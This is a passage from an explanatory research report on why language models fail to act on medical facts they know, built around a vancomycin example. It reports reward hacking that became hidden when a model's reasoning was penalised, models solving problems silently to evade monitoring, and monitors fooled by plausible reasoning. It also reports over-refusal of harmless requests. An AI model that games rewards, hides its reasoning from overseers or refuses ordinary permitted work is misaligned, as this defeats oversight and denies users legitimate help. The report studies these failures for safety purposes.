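That may be true, but the similarity score is too insensitive to clinical content to be good evidence for it. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, while two graphs of the same explanation scored 0.825. In one comparison between different cases, shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of the score, and most of the rest came from the general shape of the graphs. Two arguments could therefore get similar scores whether or not they relied on the same facts.

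The graph also depends on which model draws it. When Claude Opus 4.7 redrew 20 of the graphs, its versions had an average similarity of only 0.593 to GPT-5.4's. For a single reply, it is safer to check each edge against the text than to rely on a score for the whole graph.

### Answers that a probe can read

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can look for a fact there instead of in the text. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained two linear probes on the same hidden representations. For each option *i*, a probe computes a score

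*sᵢ* = **w***ᵢ* · **h** + *bᵢ*

where **h** is the hidden representation, and training sets the weights **w***ᵢ* and the constant *bᵢ*. The probe picks the option with the highest score. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct answer, and the prediction probe learned to predict the answer the model would give. If the knowledge probe is right more often than the model, the hidden representation contains information about the correct answer that the model isn't using. Park and colleagues call this the knowledge-prediction gap.

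Its size depended heavily on the type of question:

| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Its knowledge probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Its knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics) | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

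The gap was about 20 points on common misconceptions but almost zero on biomedical questions. So there is little sign that these two small models had the right answer internally when they gave a wrong one about biomedical research. This result may not extend to treatment decisions, where a model has to bring up a relevant fact that the question doesn't mention.

Part of the gap may also come from training the probes on the correct answers. On the BBQ questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while its probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe could outperform the model just by learning that "undetermined" is often correct in this test, even if the model had no hidden knowledge of the individual answers.

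Park and colleagues also adjusted the models' hidden representations to bring the models' choices closer to the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. So information of this kind can change the model's answer, but the adjustment would also pass on any pattern the probe had learned from the answer key.

Basu and colleagues report a much larger gap in medicine. They gave 400 short patient cases and messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its hidden representations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtract the 45% from the AUC and report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal information and its behavior.

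An AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, and 45% is the share of hazards that the model flagged, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The 45% is also too low, because the program that graded the replies searched for keywords and missed some warnings. An improved version raised the figure to 73%.

The hazardous and harmless cases also differ in who wrote them. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell the physician's writing from the patients' would classify 91.7% of the hazards and 73.4% of the harmless cases correctly, giving an AUC of about 0.83, the average of the two. The actual probe's AUC was 0.982, so it probably detected some medical content as well, but that figure is not a fair measure of the model's knowledge of hazards.

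### What a linear probe can show

A successful linear probe shows that a simple calculation can recover a piece of information from a hidden representation. In the vancomycin case, researchers could train a probe on other drugs to separate those the gut absorbs well from those it doesn't, then apply it just before the model writes "capsules". The training set should include drugs with the same ending but different absorption, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting "-mycin".

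If the probe classified vancomycin correctly, we would know that the information was there but not that the model used it. The information could be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the last layer of image models that count objects, a probe could read the count from parts of the representation that no longer affected the model's answer. It also found the reverse in the middle layers, where replacing some parts changed the answer even though a probe could read little from them.

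To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones the model relied on. Changing features chosen partly by how active they were affected the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as changing the closest ones. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards did not correct any of the missed hazards. They changed only one layer, and later layers may have compensated.

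A probe's failure to find information is also inconclusive. The information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, or the researchers may have probed the wrong token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a probe's estimate of harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Probes that read a single token had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for probes that combined information from many tokens. A single reading taken just before "capsules" could therefore easily be misleading.

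### A form for recording failures

Hospitals that find such an error need to record enough information for someone to test it later. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review process modelled on the meetings in which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. The clinician fills in a form with the prompt, the model's output, what a safe output would have been, what went wrong and what harm could have followed. An investigator then adds details such as the model version, its settings and any logs.

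Reviewers classify each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. One of the mechanisms, "detection-action dissociation", seems similar to the failure in the vancomycin reply, although the paper doesn't define it.

Mui and colleagues tried the form on five constructed cases. In one, a 72-year-old who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a urinary infection. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding. The model also wrote that no further medication review was necessary. The reviewers classified the mechanism as a failure to recognise the interaction.

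The output alone can't support that diagnosis, because the model may well know about the interaction. The form has no field for the results of asking the model about the fact separately or running the same prompt again. Adding the results of the six tests would give reviewers a better basis for naming a mechanism. The investigator's details would help with repeat tests, which are informative only if they use the same model and instructions.

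Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, four for each case. But both reviewers had helped write the paper, and five cases are too few to show that other people would agree. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the process in practice. The process covers only the use of AI by health care staff, so it would exclude the man who poisoned himself with bromide and anyone at home who asked a chatbot about an infected leg.

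### Steps that the model doesn't write

Readers can learn less from a transcript when the model doesn't write down all of its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One of the institute's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from an estimated six minutes for the earlier models tested. Inferring from poor absorption that capsules would be useless takes much less reasoning than solving these problems.

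A model may therefore perform a reasoning step without writing it down. If GPT-6 Astra recommended an injection without mentioning absorption, it would not necessarily have been guessing. If it recommended capsules, it might have made the inference about absorption silently but given more weight to something else.

A fuller transcript doesn't always help the reader either. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. Plausible reasoning may have made the actions look acceptable, much as the correct note about injection makes the capsules look like a considered choice.

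Silent reasoning also weakens the tests that edit the reply. If someone deletes the note about injection, a capable model can still recall the fact without writing it. An unchanged answer could then mean either that the fact had no influence or that the model recalled it silently.

The tester can avoid this problem by asking the original question about a patient with an MRSA infection of the bowel, which capsules can treat and an injection can't. A model that uses the fact about absorption should recommend an injection for the leg and capsules for the bowel. If it recommends capsules equally often for both, it is not using the fact. The tester should repeat the comparison with less familiar drugs, whose approved uses the model is less likely to have memorised. This test works even when the tester can't see any of the model's reasoning, but it can't show which step of the reasoning failed.

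## Making recalled facts govern the recommendation

A model that never learned that the gut absorbs little vancomycin needs a different fix from one that recalls this fact but still recommends capsules. Developers can intervene during training, before the model answers, or after it recalls the fact but before it makes a recommendation. Each kind of intervention fixes only some versions of the failure.

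### Judging the request first

The earliest remedy makes the model decide whether a request is sound before trying to fulfil it. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, using FaultyScience, a set of more than 15,000 flawed science questions. About 100 students supplied questions with natural errors, such as a false premise or missing information. The test used 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable as written.

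The researchers gave each question to a model with three different instructions: to answer it, to answer it but point out any problem that prevented a valid answer, and only to judge whether it had such a problem. The table shows how often each model recognised the problem.

| Model | Asked to judge the question | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.0% | 40.1% | 10.8% |
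| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.2% | 27.8% | 10.2% |

Ahn and colleagues use "know-act gap" for the difference between how a model does when judging a question and when answering it. The gap is 84 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 53 for GPT-4, both older models. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from decks that contain 543, then returns 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 club cards were left. When asked to judge the question, it pointed out that Jake had taken more club cards than the decks contained.

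The gap probably overstates what the models knew, because every test question was faulty. A model that objected to everything would score 100% when asked to judge them. A fairer test would mix in sound questions and count objections to those as errors.

The researchers attribute this to the way a model writes one token at a time without separately deciding whether to answer or object, so that once it has begun a calculation, it tends to continue. They read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 identified the fault only when asked to judge the question. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking it against basic facts about the world. In about 25%, it answered whichever part of the question made sense, and in about 12% it seemed to favor a helpful-sounding reply over an objection. These patterns fit the researchers' explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learned that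 people who ask questions usually want answers.

To create a separate decision, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 to begin every response with a label that means either "diagnose" or "answer". Qwen2.5 itself wrote a diagnosis and an ordinary answer for each of about 14,400 faulty questions, and the training used both. Training normally averages the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, over the whole response. A wrong label would barely affect the average for a long answer, so the researchers counted it separately:

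*L* = *L*(label) + (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the losses on the *n* tokens after the label. The label therefore counts as much as all the text that follows it. The researchers also multiplied the loss on ordinary answers by 0.6, which gave the diagnoses more weight.

After this training, Qwen2.5 recognised the fault in 67.8% of the test questions without a hint, up from 10.8%. Its score on graduate-level science questions hardly changed. Because Qwen2.5 wrote its own training examples, the improvement is good evidence that it already had much of the knowledge it needed.

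A second version, trained on GPT-4's responses, recognised 42.7% of the faults. When tested on sound questions, it chose the label "diagnose" for about 32% of a set about causation and 20% of the graduate-level set. It usually answered these questions anyway, but about 13% of its replies to the causation questions were diagnoses. The training set contained only questions that at least one annotator had judged faulty, so the model had little chance to learn what a sound question looks like.

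This method suits requests that contain the mistake, such as a question about what dose of vancomycin capsules to take for an infected leg. It would help a model that can make the bridging inference but doesn't make it unprompted. But in the original example, the user asks a sound question and the model introduces the capsules itself. A check on the request would find nothing wrong, so the model would also have to check its draft answer.

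### A rule for vancomycin

A check on the draft could take the form of a list of required fields. The model fills them in before it recommends a drug, and a separate program blocks the recommendation if the entries conflict. Here are the fields for two infections:

| Field | Infected leg | Infected bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Vancomycin | Vancomycin |
| Form | Capsule | Capsule |
| Route | By mouth | By mouth |
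| Infection to be treated | MRSA in the skin | Enterocolitis due to MRSA |
| Where the drug has to act | Skin | Inside the bowel |
| Where this form takes it | Inside the bowel | Inside the bowel |
| Reason for choosing this form | Convenience | The drug stays in the bowel |
| Result | Blocked | Allowed |

The program could apply three rules, based on the FDA labels discussed earlier:

1. If the drug is vancomycin, the route is by mouth and the infection is outside the bowel, block the recommendation.
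2. If the drug is vancomycin, the route is into a vein and the illness is *C. difficile* diarrhoea or staphylococcal enterocolitis, block the recommendation.
3. If the entry for the infection is missing or doesn't say where it is, ask before going further.

A recommendation that satisfies these rules could still be wrong because of an allergy, the dose or another drug the patient takes. The rules apply to the infection the drug is meant to treat, so a patient with both an infected leg and *C. difficile* diarrhoea could still receive capsules for the diarrhoea.

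The rule for minoxidil tablets should be less strict, because they are a reasonable choice for some patients. The program could require a reason for choosing them and pass the case to a clinician.

The row about where the dosage form delivers the drug contains most of the bridging inference. If the model fills it in from memory, it could correct a lapse, but a model that lacks the fact might guess, and one that has already chosen capsules might enter whatever supports them. Filling in the row from a database of drug labels would be safer and would also help with missing facts. The entry for the infection should come from the patient's record or the user's own words, so that the model can't get a blocked recommendation accepted by changing the illness.

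The program also has to enforce the result, because a model can complete every field correctly and then recommend the capsules. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar error it calls approval prior bias, in which a system correctly concludes that a case doesn't meet the criteria but commits to the wrong decision. The paper's remedy is to require the system to commit to a decision in the same step that weighs the case. This makes the decision less likely to contradict the conclusion, but a model still makes the decision. A program that blocks capsules for skin infections works regardless of what the model recommends.

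### When a check should run

MDIA, a medical system from the company TietAI, contains a check of this kind. It passes each case through a series of language-model modules, mostly versions of Google's Gemini. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) tests the system on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks that OpenAI drew from real conversations with clinicians.

When a user asks MDIA for a document such as a discharge leaflet, the system first checks the drugs and the patient's condition against a short table of dangerous combinations, such as ACE inhibitors in pregnancy or anti-inflammatory painkillers for someone with gut bleeding. If it finds a match, it refuses or adds a warning in the document's language.

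One example is a request to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so the fever mentioned in the leaflet is a reason not to recommend it. A model that only translated the leaflet accurately would pass on the error.

At one stage, the developers ran the check on every type of task, and MDIA's score on a sample of 50 tasks fell by 13.8 percentage points. The model had begun to refuse educational requests that merely mentioned a drug. The developers then limited the check to documents that tell someone what to take, and explicitly excluded tasks such as drafting talking points for talking to a colleague who thinks vaccines cause autism.

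The vancomycin rule would need a similar limit. It should run when the model recommends capsules for an infection, but not when a pharmacy student asks why capsules don't treat skin infections.

MDIA's final score was 62.7%, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. The difference is within the margin of error, and the score covers the whole system, including its searches and specialist modules, so it doesn't measure the drug check alone. Most of the table's entries are contraindications, which wouldn't cover vancomycin capsules for a skin infection. But the table also includes a rule against using one skin medicine on the face, so its format could also hold other rules about where a drug goes.

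### Checking prescriptions against leaflets

A short table only covers the combinations that someone thought to include. PharmGraph-Auditor, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, uses rules that language models extract from drug leaflets. To check a prescription, it works in four steps:

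1. A language model divides the job into specific questions, such as whether the dose is right.
2. Ordinary software looks up the rules for each question.
3. The software keeps the dosing rule that best fits the patient, such as one for a 65-year-old with poor kidney function.
4. A language model writes a report that links each finding to the leaflet's text.

If a rule depends on kidney function but the patient's record has no kidney test, the report lists the result as missing. The vancomycin reply needed a similar check of what must be true for a given form of the drug to work.

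The researchers tested the system on the records and prescriptions of 100 hospital inpatients. They looked for five types of problem in each, which gave 500 checks and 37 real problems. These counts follow from the percentages they published:

| Reviewer | Problems found, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 |
| The hospital's older rule-based system | 25 | 23 |
| A senior pharmacist working from memory | 17 | 0 |

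PharmGraph-Auditor's main advantage over the older system was that it raised fewer false alarms. Clinicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The older system also missed every problem involving special groups of patients, such as people with poor kidney function. Its rules could only use facts entered in the right fields, and according to the researchers, this information was often in clinicians' notes instead.

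The comparison with the pharmacist favours PharmGraph-Auditor because the same pharmacist produced the answer key by reviewing the prescriptions again with help from the system's own database. If the database didn't cover a problem and the pharmacist didn't remember it, the problem would be missing from the key, and the system couldn't lose marks for overlooking it.

PharmGraph-Auditor was least reliable when checking whether a drug suited the patient's illness, and only 46% of those alarms were correct. For example, it flagged the salt water that nurses use to flush intravenous lines, because the leaflet doesn't list this as a treatment. An order for vancomycin capsules to treat a leg infection would probably fall under the same check. A rule that blocked every use missing from a leaflet would catch that order, but it would also stop a lot of ordinary hospital practice.

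### Looking facts up

Many medical products use retrieval, in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. This can supply a fact the model never learned, or one it learned but wouldn't have recalled, but the model still has to apply that fact.

A second experiment with PharmGraph-Auditor shows the difference. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro read drug leaflets and write more than 1,000 prescriptions that broke their instructions. They then compared three ways of finding the errors:

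| What the model received | Errors found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 52% | 39% |
| The whole leaflet | 76% | 58% |
| Targeted checks with the relevant rules | 95% | 79% |

A model with the whole leaflet in its prompt still missed about a quarter of the errors, even though the leaflet contained the evidence for each one. Dividing the job into specific questions and supplying only the relevant rules caught most of the errors it had missed. Real prescriptions would probably be harder for all three methods, because these errors were artificial and each contradicted a passage in the leaflet.

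In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested retrieval from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. Both work for Samyama, which makes the database software they used. They gave four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions with and without access to a graph.

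On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a large public graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction, which is within the margin of error. On questions about invented drugs and diseases, the graph raised the models' accuracy from no better than guessing to 99–100%.

The researchers then mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones. Without the graph, the models answered every question about the textbook facts correctly but scored between 22.5% and 32.5% on the invented ones. The graph raised those scores to 100%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that retrieval helps only when the decisive fact is outside the model's training and the model can't infer it.

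The results are good evidence that retrieval fills gaps in knowledge, but weaker evidence that it does nothing for facts the model already knows, because a model that already scores 100% can't improve. The questions in the mixed test also asked for the fact directly, so they couldn't reveal a failure to use it.

The exam questions are more informative on this point. GPT-4.1 nano got about 29% of them wrong without the graph and 27% wrong with it. If missing facts had caused most of these errors and the search had found those facts, the improvement should have been larger. The model may have received the right facts and not applied them, or the search may have returned the wrong facts. The search found something in the graph for 82% of the questions, but not necessarily the facts needed to answer them.

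For the vancomycin question, a search based on the user's words would look for antibiotics that treat MRSA in the skin, and would probably find guidelines that recommend vancomycin. It might miss the sentence in the capsule label about other types of infection, because the user hasn't mentioned capsules. A second search for "vancomycin capsules" and "skin infection", after the model has drafted its answer, would be much more likely to find that sentence.

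### Panels of models

Another remedy is to have several models discuss a case, hoping that one will notice what another has missed. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems, in which copies of a language model take on roles such as medical specialist, exchange opinions and settle on an answer. An automated auditor followed 14,400 cases, looking for ten types of failure.

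In 98.4% of cases, the models at some point repeated their first opinions instead of going back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the final answer relied on the authority of a role more than on the evidence. In 5.1%, the panel overruled a minority that had the right answer, and in 5.5% it ignored a contradiction. In some contradictions, several models chose the same option for incompatible reasons, and the panel counted this as agreement.

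The 5.1% is a share of all audited cases, so it doesn't measure how often a panel took account of a correct minority when it had one. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* cites a much higher figure, 24% to 38%, apparently from an earlier version of the same research. The newer figure comes from four times as many cases but is still approximate. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures the auditor reported, across all ten types, and agreed with 152.

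A panel of copies of the same model can correct a failure to use a known fact if one member connects the fact to the recommendation and the others act on it. A panel is less likely to supply a missing fact, because the copies have usually learned the same things. They also share the same familiar associations, so several might independently suggest capsules and treat their agreement as confirmation.

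A majority vote can also discard the decisive fact, as when one panel member writes that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin but four others prefer capsules. A better procedure would require the panel to answer any safety objection before recommending the drug, even if only one member raised it. The answer would have to address the objection itself, since otherwise the panel could just repeat that capsules are convenient.

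### Training a model to act on its calculations

Checks and panels leave the model unchanged, but training can change what it does by default. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied the problem in a simple game. A player has 50 turns to press buttons, and each button gives random rewards around its own hidden average. An untried button may give more than the best one so far, which the player is tempted to keep pressing.

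A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payment so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second part of the score falls as the player learns more about the button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

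The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

In the published example, the model has pressed only the blue and green buttons. It writes that all the others have infinite scores, then states that green has the highest score and presses green. As in the vancomycin reply, the text contains a fact that rules out the choice. The 87% is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, because whenever a button was untried, the model could get the calculation right just by noticing that.

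Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn more reward more likely. They trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) on the models' own written reasoning, with the payments from the buttons as the reward. Both models played better afterwards. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing an untried button increased the share that models tried during training from 50% to 70%.

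The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, not in the models they trained. Those models may have learned to try new buttons without becoming more likely to follow their own calculations.

The most effective change was a rule that made the models try every button once at the start. With this rule and no extra training, Gemma 2 27B came close to the standard strategy. The rule removed the neglected decision from the model's control, much as a program would by blocking capsules for skin infections.

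### Training a model to apply a safety rule

Developers can also train a model to include the missing step in its reasoning. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to recall the relevant part of a written safety policy and reason about it before it answers. Kim and colleagues (2025) used a shorter version in *R1-ACT* that relies on what the model has already learned about harm.

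In one study, small models that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary models, but they complied with most of the harmful ones. Instructing an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each request before responding reduced its compliance from 82.7% to 51.0% without further training.

The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 three-step examples, in which the model restates the problem, says whether the request is harmful, and either stops or works out a solution. They compared this method with SafeChain, which trains on ordinary reasoning that a filter has classified as safe, and STAR-1, which is based on deliberative alignment. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 examples for each method.

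| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests that look harmful | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 99.6% | 58.1% |
| SafeChain | 72.2% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| STAR-1 | 17.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| R1-ACT | 9.8% | 88.0% | 59.8% |

R1-ACT had the best balance here. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it again complied with fewer harmful requests than STAR-1 (11.1% compared with 18.7%), but also with fewer harmless ones (84.4% compared with 88.0%). Its mistakes included refusing to explain how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) and helping with a question about making chlorine gas "for educational purposes".

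It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the step that assesses harm. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only to refuse, without this step, cut its compliance with harmful requests even further, to 2.1%, and it met 65.2% of the harmless requests. Adding the assessment lowered compliance with harmless requests to 25.2%, and then replacing some of the harmful examples with 100 harmless ones raised it to 88.0%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the harmless examples but without the assessment, so the examples may account for most of the improvement.

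Both methods teach a model to recognise harmful requests, but a question about an infected leg isn't harmful. For drug recommendations, the equivalent step would be for the model to state where the medicine has to act and whether the proposed form gets it there. This might help a model that knows the fact but doesn't use it, or one that tends to settle on an answer early, but it wouldn't supply a missing fact.

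The training examples would have to include infections that capsules can treat as well as ones they can't. Otherwise, the model might learn to avoid capsules altogether, just as models trained mostly on refusals refuse too much.

### Rewards for individual steps

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, but a developer can also reward steps in the reasoning. The total could be

*R* = *R*(answer) + *λ* × (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)

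where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the rewards for *k* steps and *λ* sets how much the steps count. For the leg infection, a grader could give one point for stating that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin and another for inferring that capsules wouldn't reach the skin. This gives a model that skips the inference more precise feedback than a single mark for a wrong answer.

Such rewards would help less with a model like Gemma 2 27B, which already wrote mostly correct steps but then did not use them. It could earn nearly all the reward for its reasoning and still press the wrong button. To correct this, the reward would have to depend on whether the answer follows from the steps. The obvious way to do this is to penalise a model when its recommendation contradicts a fact it has stated.

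### How a penalty could teach silence

A model can avoid that penalty by no longer recommending capsules, or by still recommending them and leaving out the note about injection. Both remove the contradiction from the text, but only the first helps the patient. If leaving out the note is easier to learn than choosing treatments correctly, training could teach the model to do that instead.

Google has seen something similar with a different penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly) to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't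 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This was one accidental run, and it concerned shortcuts, not facts about drugs. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward, so a model could learn to omit the note about injection even without an obvious motive to hide it. A reply that recommends capsules would be penalized only if it included the note.

The reply without the note would also be harder to catch. The note can make bad advice look well considered, but it gives a pharmacist something to question and lets a program detect the conflict. Without it, a reviewer has to already know that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin. A developer who measured success by counting contradictions would find fewer of them and might conclude that the training had worked.

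A safer approach is to reward recommendations on matched pairs of cases, such as the leg and bowel infections, without penalising the reasoning. The model gets the reward only if it gets both cases right, so it gets nothing for always recommending the same form of the drug. It also gains nothing by leaving out a fact, because the grader never reads the reasoning.

The model could still memorise the two answers for vancomycin, so the training would need many drugs, with others kept back for testing. The developer should also track how many of the model's wrong recommendations mention the fact that rules them out. The training is working if wrong recommendations become rarer, but if they stay as common and fewer of them mention the fact, the model has learned to leave it out.
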